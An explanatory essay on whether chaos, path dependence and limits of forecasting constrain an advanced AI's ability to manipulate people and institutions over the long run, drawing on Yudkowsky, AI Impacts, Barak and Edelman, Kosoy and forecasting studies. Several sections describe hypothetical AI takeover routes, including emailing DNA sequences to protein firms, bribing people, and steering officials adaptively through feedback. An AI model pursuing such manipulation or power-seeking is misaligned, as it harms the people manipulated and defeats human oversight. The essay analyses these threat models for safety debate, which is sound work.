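# Does the unpredictability of society limit long-range manipulation by an advanced AI?

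## What is the argument that society is too unpredictable to manipulate over the long run?

Long-range manipulation means influencing people through a chain of steps to reach a distant goal that they have not agreed to. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence think a very capable AI could gain power this way even if it could only answer questions, give advice and send messages. Others object that human affairs are too unpredictable for any planner, however intelligent, to work out the whole chain in advance. The dispute draws on chaos theory, research into forecasting, and control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a target.

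### The claim under attack

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system with sufficiently high cognitive powers, "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little trouble working its way up to overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry in a given time, so an ordinary text chat would presumably count. He also writes that, for a machine much smarter than people, just being able to produce "outputs that humans look at" is probably sufficient.

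His own illustration relies mostly on chemistry. The AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a first tiny factory, which builds the real machinery. The only people involved are the firm that fills the order and the person who mixes the proteins, so the plan doesn't depend on how a parliament or a market will behave in five years. But his claim is much broader. If any channel will do, then an AI that has no laboratory within reach and can only talk to advisers, officials and executives should succeed too, and the objection from unpredictability is about that kind of AI.

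The argument usually starts from a more extravagant story. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions about the future of AI, retells it. In the story, someone has confined an AI to a box so that it can only converse. The AI says something to the person at the keyboard, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow, ending in nanofactories that can kill everyone.

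Heninger and Johnson call this story ridiculous. They argue that somewhere along the chain, an event will depend on something that chaos makes unpredictable, and no intelligence could see past that point. They also admit in a footnote that they have never found the story in writing and are relying on "oral tradition", so it is a caricature, or at least has no known author. It is still useful because it isolates one odd feature, which is that the AI makes a single remark and everything after that happens without it. Yudkowsky's essay lists a different case among the dangerous ones, a machine smart enough to treat humans as "manipulable machinery" that also has a two-way channel to them and so receives their responses.

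### Letters, conversations, pinball and weather

A *fixed plan* is a sequence of actions chosen at the start and carried out without looking at the results. Engineers call this open-loop control. A posted letter is a fixed plan, because the writer has to guess the reader's doubts in advance and cannot withdraw a sentence that offends. The boxed AI in the tone-of-voice story is, in effect, also following a fixed plan. An *adaptive strategy* is a rule that chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control. A person in conversation can use an adaptive strategy by watching the listener's face and changing what they say next.

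People deciding under uncertainty have more need of a good long-range forecast when they cannot revise the decision later. A research summary from the American Economic Association uses the example of a farmer, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot swap it when the weather turns a couple of months later. Planners who are adapting to slow changes, by contrast, can often revise their decisions repeatedly as they get new information.

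*Chaos* is behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they determine the outcome. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom more or less wherever it started, but a pinball bouncing among round bumpers is chaotic. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* that within about a dozen bounces, an error the width of an atom grows large enough to determine whether the ball hits the next bumper.

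*Path dependence* is easy to confuse with chaos. It is a process in which early, often accidental, events shape which outcome later becomes settled. For example, a few people happen to cross a new lawn along one line, the grass wears thin there, and a year later everybody walks that way. In both cases, nobody can predict the outcome at the start. But a chaotic process keeps magnifying new accidents for as long as it stays chaotic, while the lawn magnifies only a few early ones, after which anyone can predict where people will walk. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes a relative of path dependence from the chaos literature, "multistable" chaos, in which a system can fall into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts.

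A *baseline* is a simple forecast used for comparison, such as the historical average or "no change". The *forecast horizon* is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the baseline. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for weather at about ten days, after which large atmospheric simulations do worse than a guess based on local climate records. Some baselines can still be informative past the horizon. For example, someone planning a wedding for next June can use how often it rains there in June to decide whether to get a tent.

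### The objection, premise by premise

In its full form the objection goes like this:

1. A route to power through messages has many steps.
2. Each step passes through people and institutions, and their responses decide whether the next step is open.
3. Nobody can predict those responses far ahead, and extra intelligence does not lift the limit.
4. Anyone who plans the route needs such predictions.
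5. So no intelligence can plan the route.

The premise that many steps are needed looks reasonable for most routes that people have imagined. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman mention setting up many companies to raise large sums, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories in secret. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a shorter route, such as Yudkowsky's beaker, though that route may have other problems.

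For unpredictability to limit an advanced AI as well as clever humans, it has to come from the world itself, because a better planner could overcome limits that lay only in the planner. Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to argue for such a limit. They contrast it with the view of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain. They allow their superintelligence any amount of thinking power, memory and computation, and require only that it obey the laws of physics. It still has to work from approximate knowledge, because instruments have finite precision, calculations are rounded, outside disturbances interfere, and heat and quantum effects add noise at small enough scales. These small errors grow in a chaotic system, though Heninger and Johnson are cautious about whether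 a society is one.

The clearest statement of the step from prediction to planning comes at the end of Heninger's pinball essay. He says that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well, so there is a ceiling on skill. He acknowledges that some people are nevertheless very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, steady it, and send it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flipper. They keep it away from the bumpers as much as they can. Heninger takes this as support for his view, since the players improve by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. These players also have to predict only one shot at a time, however long the game lasts.

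### Two versions that claim different things

Heninger and Johnson's argument starts with the individual brain. One way to manipulate someone would be to build an accurate emulation of them, try thousands of remarks on it, and use whichever worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos would undermine this method. Wherever the brain's activity is chaotic, even a copy as exact as physics allows would diverge from the original within about a second. The manipulator would have to fall back on rules of thumb about how people tend to behave, like those people already use on each other, and the limit on that sort of skill may be fairly low. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes only that if some human responses are inherently unpredictable, it is harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person.

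AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) is more tentative about society as a whole, where the numbered argument most needs support. It professes "little expertise" on the subject and finds it plausible that societies have both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics, depending on the circumstances and the aspect considered. The claim that no one can foresee how a legislature or an industry will respond over ten years therefore needs evidence from elsewhere.

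Barak and Edelman argue that the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and humans equipped with short-term AI tools. A goal is short-term, in their sense, if people can judge the finished product on its merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A strategy for a company's next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They picture two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive might propose something like a queen sacrifice in chess, which looks terrible and can be justified only by an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies, and the board would have to follow it blindly.

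They doubt that such "three-dimensional chess" would be worthwhile. They argue that forecasting error grows with the time horizon until even a sophisticated agent does no better than simple heuristics, and more intelligence then helps little. As evidence, they cite test scores of Swedish executives, politicians and professionals. They use the word "chaotic" loosely, noting in a footnote that real-world systems need not meet the formal definition, though sensitivity to starting conditions is crucial. They say that an AI would not have much of an edge in making and executing long-term plans, not that it would be unable to do so. In the numbered argument, this would replace the conclusion with a weaker one, that intelligence is not much help in long-term planning.

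Barak and Edelman define a strategy as a rule for choosing an action in light of all the previous ones. That is much closer to an adaptive strategy than to a plan that can't be changed once it starts, so they aren't really objecting to the tone-of-voice story. They find it implausible that a huge branching plan could be worked out in advance. Such a plan does respond to events, but its value depends on whether the planner foresaw the branches correctly.

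AI Impacts does not endorse the strongest reading of either version. It says that the tone-of-voice story is "not a crux for many people". Most people who worry about AI have other reasons, so their views don't depend on whether the story is possible. It also thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that humans with narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could compete effectively with a superintelligence. Humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. AI Impacts thinks their argument suggests that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

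### The main reply

A manipulator can see how people respond to one message before choosing the next, so it does not have to predict their responses. It does need some way to tell whether it is getting closer to its goal and some power to correct course when it is not.

This reply denies the fourth premise, that anyone who plans the route needs long-range predictions. It doesn't dispute the first three, so someone can make it and still agree that the road to power is long, that it runs through people at every step, and that societies are as chaotic as anyone claims. The reply also doesn't defend the scenario in which a boxed AI makes one remark and then falls silent.

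If "plan" means a fixed plan, the fourth premise is hard to dispute, at least for a route that depends on exactly how people respond. The conclusion then follows, but it doesn't apply to an AI that stays in the conversation. If "plan" also covers adaptive strategies, the conclusion would rule out what Yudkowsky fears, but the fourth premise becomes a substantial claim that needs its own defence.

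The same ambiguity appears in economics. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, observe that people who lament poor long-run forecasts often confuse the presence of long-run uncertainty with the need for long-run predictability. When decision-makers can adjust as they go, short-run predictions can replace long-run ones, but only partly. The setting also matters, because their decision-maker is adapting to a changing environment, which is easier than pushing a society somewhere it has not agreed to go.

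AI Impacts also raises the idea behind the reply in its own work. It notes that humans might be controllable even if they are not predictable, as long as the controller can make the right correction each time events begin to drift, before the drift grows too large.

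## Are societies chaotic in the mathematical sense?

Chaos theory has a formula for how far ahead a system can be forecast, but using it requires measuring how fast small errors grow. This rate is easy to measure for a pinball table, hard for the atmosphere, and perhaps impossible for a whole society.

### How fast errors grow

Suppose two copies of a system start in states that differ by a tiny amount δ. If the system is chaotic, the gap between them grows on average by the same factor in every unit of time, as money does at compound interest:

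gap after time t ≈ δ × e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is called the *Lyapunov exponent*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is negative for marbles settling in a bowl, because two marbles that start apart end up together. When it is positive, the gap doubles every 0.69/λ units of time.

A forecast stays useful until its error exceeds some tolerance Δ. Setting the gap equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the horizon:

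T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a reliable forecast depends on the logarithm of the initial error δ, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, 2.3/λ. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely adds about 3.3 days to the forecast, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 20.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially but the motion stays within bounds, as a pinball stays on its table, so the gap eventually becomes as large as the whole range of possibilities. Exponential growth alone isn't enough. If one savings account holds $100 and another $101, and both earn 5 per cent interest, the gap between them grows exponentially, but it stays at 1 per cent of the smaller balance, and both balances are easy to forecast.

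A system can also be chaotic and still be predictable over any period that matters to people. AI Impacts thinks that the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle might be chaotic, but that its Lyapunov time (1/λ) is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, compared with less than a second for neurons. So a planner who knew that a society was chaotic would still need to know how large λ is, and for which aspect of the society.

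### Twelve bounces

Heninger's pinball table is level and frictionless, with three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius, set 5 centimetres apart. Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d. Because the bumper is curved, the angle at which the ball hits it is off by at least d/2 (in radians, with d in centimetres). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is off by twice as much, or at least d. After travelling 5 centimetres to the next bumper, the ball is off by at least 5d.

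Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, which makes λ about 1.6 per bounce. Heninger gets his figure of about a dozen bounces from this growth rate. Twelve bounces multiply an atom-sized error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres by 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a bumper.

| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
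| a thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
| a million times smaller (one atom) | 11.9 |
| a billion times smaller | 16.2 |

The aim in each row is a thousand times more accurate than in the row above, which makes another 4.3 bounces predictable. Nobody can aim as accurately as the last row requires, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. Improvement is still possible in the earlier rows, and Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras or better machining might out-predict people eight bounces ahead. This all applies only if nobody touches the ball after launch, but a real player can hit it again.

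### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere and decades of forecasts to check against what happened. They usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from the seasonal average correlate at 0.6 or better with the real ones. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the limit of useful forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. They ran a leading weather model several times from starting states that differed by a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty, and concluded that reducing the uncertainty to that level would extend useful forecasts by up to 5 days.

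If errors grew at a constant rate, another tenfold improvement would add another 5 days. Zhang and colleagues don't expect that, because small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. A forecaster who misplaces a thundercloud will be wrong about the local weather within hours, while an error in the position of a whole storm system takes days to matter. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are on smaller scales and grow faster. Suppose one improvement adds 4 days, the next 2, the next 1, and so on. The total would never pass 8 days, however many improvements followed. In a system like this, the logarithmic formula overestimates how much better measurements extend the forecast, and there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict, however good the measurements.

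Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method and experiments behind the estimate, and their criticism led to a published *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

Machine learning has so far extended the horizon of weather forecasts only a little. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing regular forecasts from a machine-learning model in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, this model's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, the improvement is equivalent to up to one extra day of lead time.

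Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the true limit of weather prediction may be much further away. They searched for starting conditions that would make 2020 forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, accurate. Because they already knew the 2020 weather, they could run a forecast, measure its error, adjust the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. With the best starting conditions, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

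Nobody could have found those starting states in 2020 without knowing the weather that followed. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They think their findings suggest that errors in small-scale weather may affect the large-scale pattern only weakly. If so, the two-week limit is wrong for large weather systems, though forecasters would still need a way to find the right starting state in time.

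The machine-learning weather models seem to get the speed of error growth wrong, so they probably can't settle how fast errors grow. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four of these models, starting from one summer day in 2021. Errors spread realistically across large distances. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, only one model, NeuralGCM, started with errors small enough to test for rapid growth, and those errors did not grow as they should.

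*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such models forecast well partly because they leave out small, fast processes. The paper describes a test on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A neural network that saw only coarse data on the slow variables forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network that saw everything. Its Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small errors grow, was about eight times smaller than the toy atmosphere's. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking each one. Ignoring detail can therefore improve a forecast, but how long the advantage lasts depends on how strongly the ignored detail disturbs what is being forecast.

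### What is known about societies

Heninger can describe a pinball's state in a few numbers and knows exactly how it moves, but no one can do the same for a country. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, a white paper for a European project on simulating societies, list several obstacles to studying social systems. Researchers often don't know which variables matter, and can't measure many of those they do know about. Random variation hides any laws there may be, and the rules governing the system can change. There is also frequently only one run to study, human history, whereas meteorologists can restart a simulated atmosphere from a slightly different state as often as they like.

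These problems make it hard to define a Lyapunov exponent for a society, let alone estimate one. A country has only one history, so nobody can start it twice from almost the same state and measure how fast the two copies separate. If the rules change, a rate of separation measured in one decade may be wrong in the next.

AI Impacts says fluids are the best examples of chaos, because physicists understand them well enough to prove that their motion is chaotic. Traffic is perhaps the closest social case, since modellers often describe it with the equations of fluids, and it may be chaotic at some rates of flow. AI Impacts also thinks markets probably contain some chaos. It says many other systems with a large number of parts seem unpredictable, but chaos in them is hard to prove.

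It is much easier to believe that societies are sensitive to small events than that they are chaotic. In the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and the presidency, by 537 votes. A rainstorm over the right few counties might have changed the result. But societies are not always this sensitive. In most other states that year, a shift of 537 votes would have made no difference. A single close vote can't establish chaos, which requires small differences to keep growing at a typical rate from one event to the next.

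Barak and Edelman are therefore wise not to claim that real-world systems meet the formal definition. But without a value for λ to put in the formula, they can't calculate a horizon or use chaos theory to show that a twenty-year plan is impossible while a two-year plan is possible. To show that, they need evidence about how well people actually forecast.

Even if social chaos turned out to be rare or slow, societies would still be hard to predict because of path dependence, people's reactions to forecasts, and future discoveries.

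### Path dependence and the Pólya urn

Mathematicians often illustrate path dependence with an urn devised by George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles towards a fixed value, but before the first draw that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

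The best guess at the final share of red balls is always the current share. Suppose r of the n balls are red. The next draw is red with probability r/n, which makes the share (r + 1)/(n + 1). Otherwise the share becomes r/(n + 1). The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is r/n, so the expected share stays the same from one draw to the next.

Suppose someone adds an extra red ball before the first draw. Red's expected final share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its chance of ending up in the majority rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If they wait until the urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, one extra red ball raises the expected share by only half a percentage point and the chance of a majority to 54 per cent. At that stage, they would have to add 50 red balls to raise the expected share to 2/3.

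The uncertainty about the final share also shrinks as balls are added. If a share p of the n balls in the urn is red, the standard deviation of the final share is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)). At the start this is 29 percentage points. Once the urn holds 70 red balls in 100, it is about 5, so the final share will probably be between 65 and 75 per cent. As with the path across the lawn, a small push has the most effect at the beginning, and people can soon predict the rough outcome.

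A manipulator can therefore have a lasting effect with a small push, if it comes early enough, without foreseeing any later draws. But even with the well-timed red ball, black still has a 1 in 4 chance of winning the majority. A real society also has many processes like this urn, and early on it is hard to tell which will ever matter. A manipulator who waits to find out will need a much larger push to change the result.

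The urn is also simpler than any society. Its rule never changes and nobody empties it and starts again, whereas a new technology can displace a standard that looked permanent. A historian also sees only one course of events, which is like seeing a single sequence of draws. The Music Lab experiment came closer to running several urns side by side, because separate groups of listeners chose from the same songs.

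### People who react, and discoveries nobody has made

A social forecast can change the outcome it predicts, whereas forecasting rain doesn't make rain any more or less likely. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If a radio station predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers may take another route and the bridge may stay clear. Helbing and Balietti include this among the difficulties they list, since the observer is part of the system and changes it.

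A forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. Suppose the share of drivers who take the bridge is 80 per cent minus 0.6 times the share that the radio announces. If the station announces 80 per cent, only 32 per cent will take it. If it announces 20 per cent, 68 per cent will. But if it announces 50 per cent, 50 per cent will. A forecaster who knows how people react can look for a forecast that will still be true after they hear it.

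A manipulator may avoid this problem by keeping its forecasts to itself, but its actions are harder to hide. Once officials or competitors suspect what it is doing, they will try to predict and block its next move. A method that worked last year may then fail because its success prompted them to respond. AI Impacts describes something similar in markets, where people have an incentive to look for patterns and respond to them. How much this limits a manipulator depends on whether anyone notices its actions.

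The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will only discover later, because if they could describe tomorrow's discovery today, they would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought this applied to calculating machines as much as to human scientists.

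The argument seems right, but it limits some forecasters more than others. Popper's predictor can't foresee its own discoveries, but it may well foresee somebody else's, as a chemistry teacher can often tell what a class will find in an experiment. An AI far ahead of human science might have a good idea of what human laboratories would learn over the next decade. It would still be unable to predict its own discoveries in that time, or those of an equally capable rival.

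Popper's argument is also compatible with predictions about the pace of discovery. An engineer can expect batteries to be cheaper in ten years without knowing which chemistry will make them cheaper. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions. He argued against grand prophecies about the course of history, which a manipulator may not need.

### Do growth and slow change make long-range planning possible?

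Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied to Barak and Edelman's essay. She thinks it applies chaos theory to the wrong kind of system. She says a chaotic system that stays within bounds often settles into a *stationary distribution*, a fixed pattern of how often each state occurs. For weather, this pattern is the climate, and past the forecast horizon, knowing today's weather doesn't improve a prediction based on the climate.

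Kosoy points out that resources and technology don't behave like this. Economies have grown and technology has advanced for a long time without settling down. Physical limits must eventually stop both, but humanity is still far from those limits. Until then, an AI could have a large advantage over people in long-term planning.

For example, suppose one company leads another by 100 units. If competition halves the lead each year, only about 0.1 units remain after ten years, and the starting position hardly matters. If nothing pulls the companies back together, the expected lead after ten years is still 100 units. Random shocks of about 10 units a year make the actual lead uncertain, but their combined effect is typically only about 32 units after ten years and would take a century to reach 100.

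Kosoy is right that chaos doesn't necessarily erase every effect of what people do today. An AI that gathered money or technology early might keep some benefit for decades, even if nobody could predict the events in between. This doesn't show that the AI would be better than people at long-range planning, because people also understand that resources accumulate, and many already plan accordingly.

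Barak's answer depends on this last point. He separates the future into a predictable part, which keeps changing but which a fairly simple baseline can predict about as well as any method, and a chaotic part, which amounts to noise in the long run. He adds that complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long periods the simple part will account for most of a forecaster's accuracy. He refers to theorems about Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer.

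Suppose, for example, that a forecaster has 101 yes-or-no facts about a country, half of them typically yes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the forecast depends on whether most of the answers are yes, it will be right about 95 per cent of the time. If it depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, it will be right only about 56 per cent of the time, because a single error reverses the result.

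Barak concedes that part of the long-run future is predictable. He and Kosoy still disagree about whether a more intelligent planner could make better use of that part than a person extending a trend line on a graph. The theorems don't settle this, because they show that some complicated rules are fragile but not that the best rule for forecasting a society is simple. Kosoy told Barak that this claim seemed suspect unless he could make it more rigorous.

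She then offered a different picture, in which many processes run at once at different speeds. The fast ones settle into a temporary balance, and that balance steers the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slowest process and work backwards. Someone who wants to dominate an industry in twenty years might first estimate the share of its engineers they would need to employ by then. From that they can work out how many to train over the next five years, and so which universities to fund this year, without knowing what any particular engineer will do on a given day.

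This is a good description of how people make long-term plans, and the toy atmosphere gives it some support. Hassanzadeh and colleagues got better forecasts of the slow variables from a network that had learned only the average effect of the fast ones. But in the toy atmosphere itself, errors in the slow variables grew just as fast as errors in the fast ones, because the fast variables kept disturbing the slow ones.

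Kosoy's method works well if fast events average out, as the daily choices of thousands of engineers might, but badly if a single fast event can redirect slower processes, as the Florida count did. Helbing and Balietti warn that fast and slow processes in social systems are often not well separated. Kosoy has shown that long-range planning is possible in some unpredictable worlds. Whether human society is one of them depends on how often a single fast event redirects slower processes, and neither she nor Barak measures that.

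## How far ahead can people and AI systems forecast political and social events?

Nobody can measure how fast small errors grow in a society, but researchers can compare forecasts with what happens, and they have done this for political events since the 1980s. More recently, they have begun to give AI systems the same kinds of question. The results give a rough idea of how far ahead people can forecast, and they show AI catching up quickly on questions that close within a few months.

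### How to score a forecast

Someone who gives the governing party a 70 per cent chance of winning an election may just have been unlucky if it loses. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and take the average. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

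Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

If the governing party wins, the 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it loses, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. (Some studies add the squares for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

Forecasters don't improve their average score by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the party would win 70 per cent of such elections. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average, while one who says 90 per cent will score 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50 per cent.

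Forecasters can score well without any skill, so their scores need to be compared with a baseline. Suppose that 2 of 100 countries without nuclear weapons will build one in the next 25 years. Someone who gives every country a 2 per cent chance will score about 0.02. This baseline score looks excellent next to 0.25, but the forecaster hasn't distinguished any country from another. A specialist who gives 50 per cent to the two future nuclear powers and 1 per cent to each of the others will score about 0.005, which is 74 per cent lower than the baseline.

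That percentage reduction is the forecaster's *skill*, which falls to zero at the forecast horizon.

### What people have managed

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports on about two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 82,000 probabilities in total. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a ruling party gaining seats, losing seats or staying about level, and many questions were about events several years away.

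On average, the experts did little better than giving each of the three possible answers an equal chance. They were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-read outsiders, and less accurate than simple rules that extended the recent trend. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, and did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field.

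Ten years later, in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that these experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out. This figure, which is sometimes quoted as the limit of political forecasting, comes from one group of experts, who had no training in forecasting and no teammates to correct them.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then showed that people can do much better, at least over shorter periods. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament, which their Good Judgment Project won. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, most of which closed within a year. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about an hour of training in probability. Teamwork and training both improved accuracy. After each year, the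 project put the top 2 per cent, whom it called *superforecasters*, in teams together. Most of them stayed well ahead the following year, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a gain of about eight months, but both horizons are under a year.

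The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the accuracy of superforecasters and subject specialists over roughly three years. In 2022 the institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people from the two groups to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had an answer, and the two groups had been about equally accurate. This suggests that a proven record on short-range questions was about as useful as knowing the subject. With only 38 questions, though, a modest difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

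Forecasters can also fail to beat a baseline over a single year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, describes two forecasting tournaments that began in 2020. Teams of social scientists received historical data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts, and forecast each of the next twelve months. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts using newer data.

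On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the historical average, a forecast of no change, a straight line through past data, or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

This fits Barak's claim that a simple baseline captures most of what anyone can predict about society. But 2020 was an unusual year to forecast. The measures were also averages over very large numbers of people, and such averages usually change so little in a year that a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. A manipulator may care more about a particular vote or appointment, where "no change" is often not a possible outcome.

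### What stays predictable for decades

Tetlock's five-year figure is an average over many subjects, and accuracy falls much faster for some than for others. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* (2012) that polls from the start of an American election year had almost no relation to the result in November, while polls from the final days came close to it. The horizon for forecasting these elections from polls is therefore less than a year.

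Population is among the easiest social trends to forecast decades ahead. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Demographers can forecast this far ahead because the people who will be 40 in twenty-five years are already alive, and birth and death rates usually change slowly.

Some political variables also change slowly. Tetlock and three colleagues tested forecasts of some of them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. All of those periods had ended by 2022.

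Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting changes in borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. A plausible explanation is that a weapons programme takes many years and leaves evidence that specialists can learn to interpret. The borders that changed most in this period were those of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which broke up within a few years.

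The 25-year result is encouraging for long-range planners, but it depends on how events happened to turn out. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if certain events had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Kosoy suggests that a planner could start with the slowest process and work backwards. Some slow processes, such as the aging of a country's population, are predictable for decades, and an AI could rely on them. But a plan to gain power would also depend on elections, appointments and business deals, and nobody has shown that people can forecast those even five years ahead with much skill.

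### AI systems have caught up on short questions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems give probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and interest rates. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. The institute compares the AI systems with superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024.

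In late 2025 the superforecasters were still clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected from the trend that AI would match them in late 2026, give or take a year or so.

In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

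Cassi's system was still slightly behind the superforecasters overall. If it were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41 per cent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real human lead. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time the institute had seen an AI do so.

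Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* says the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems are now answering different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set is. It agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

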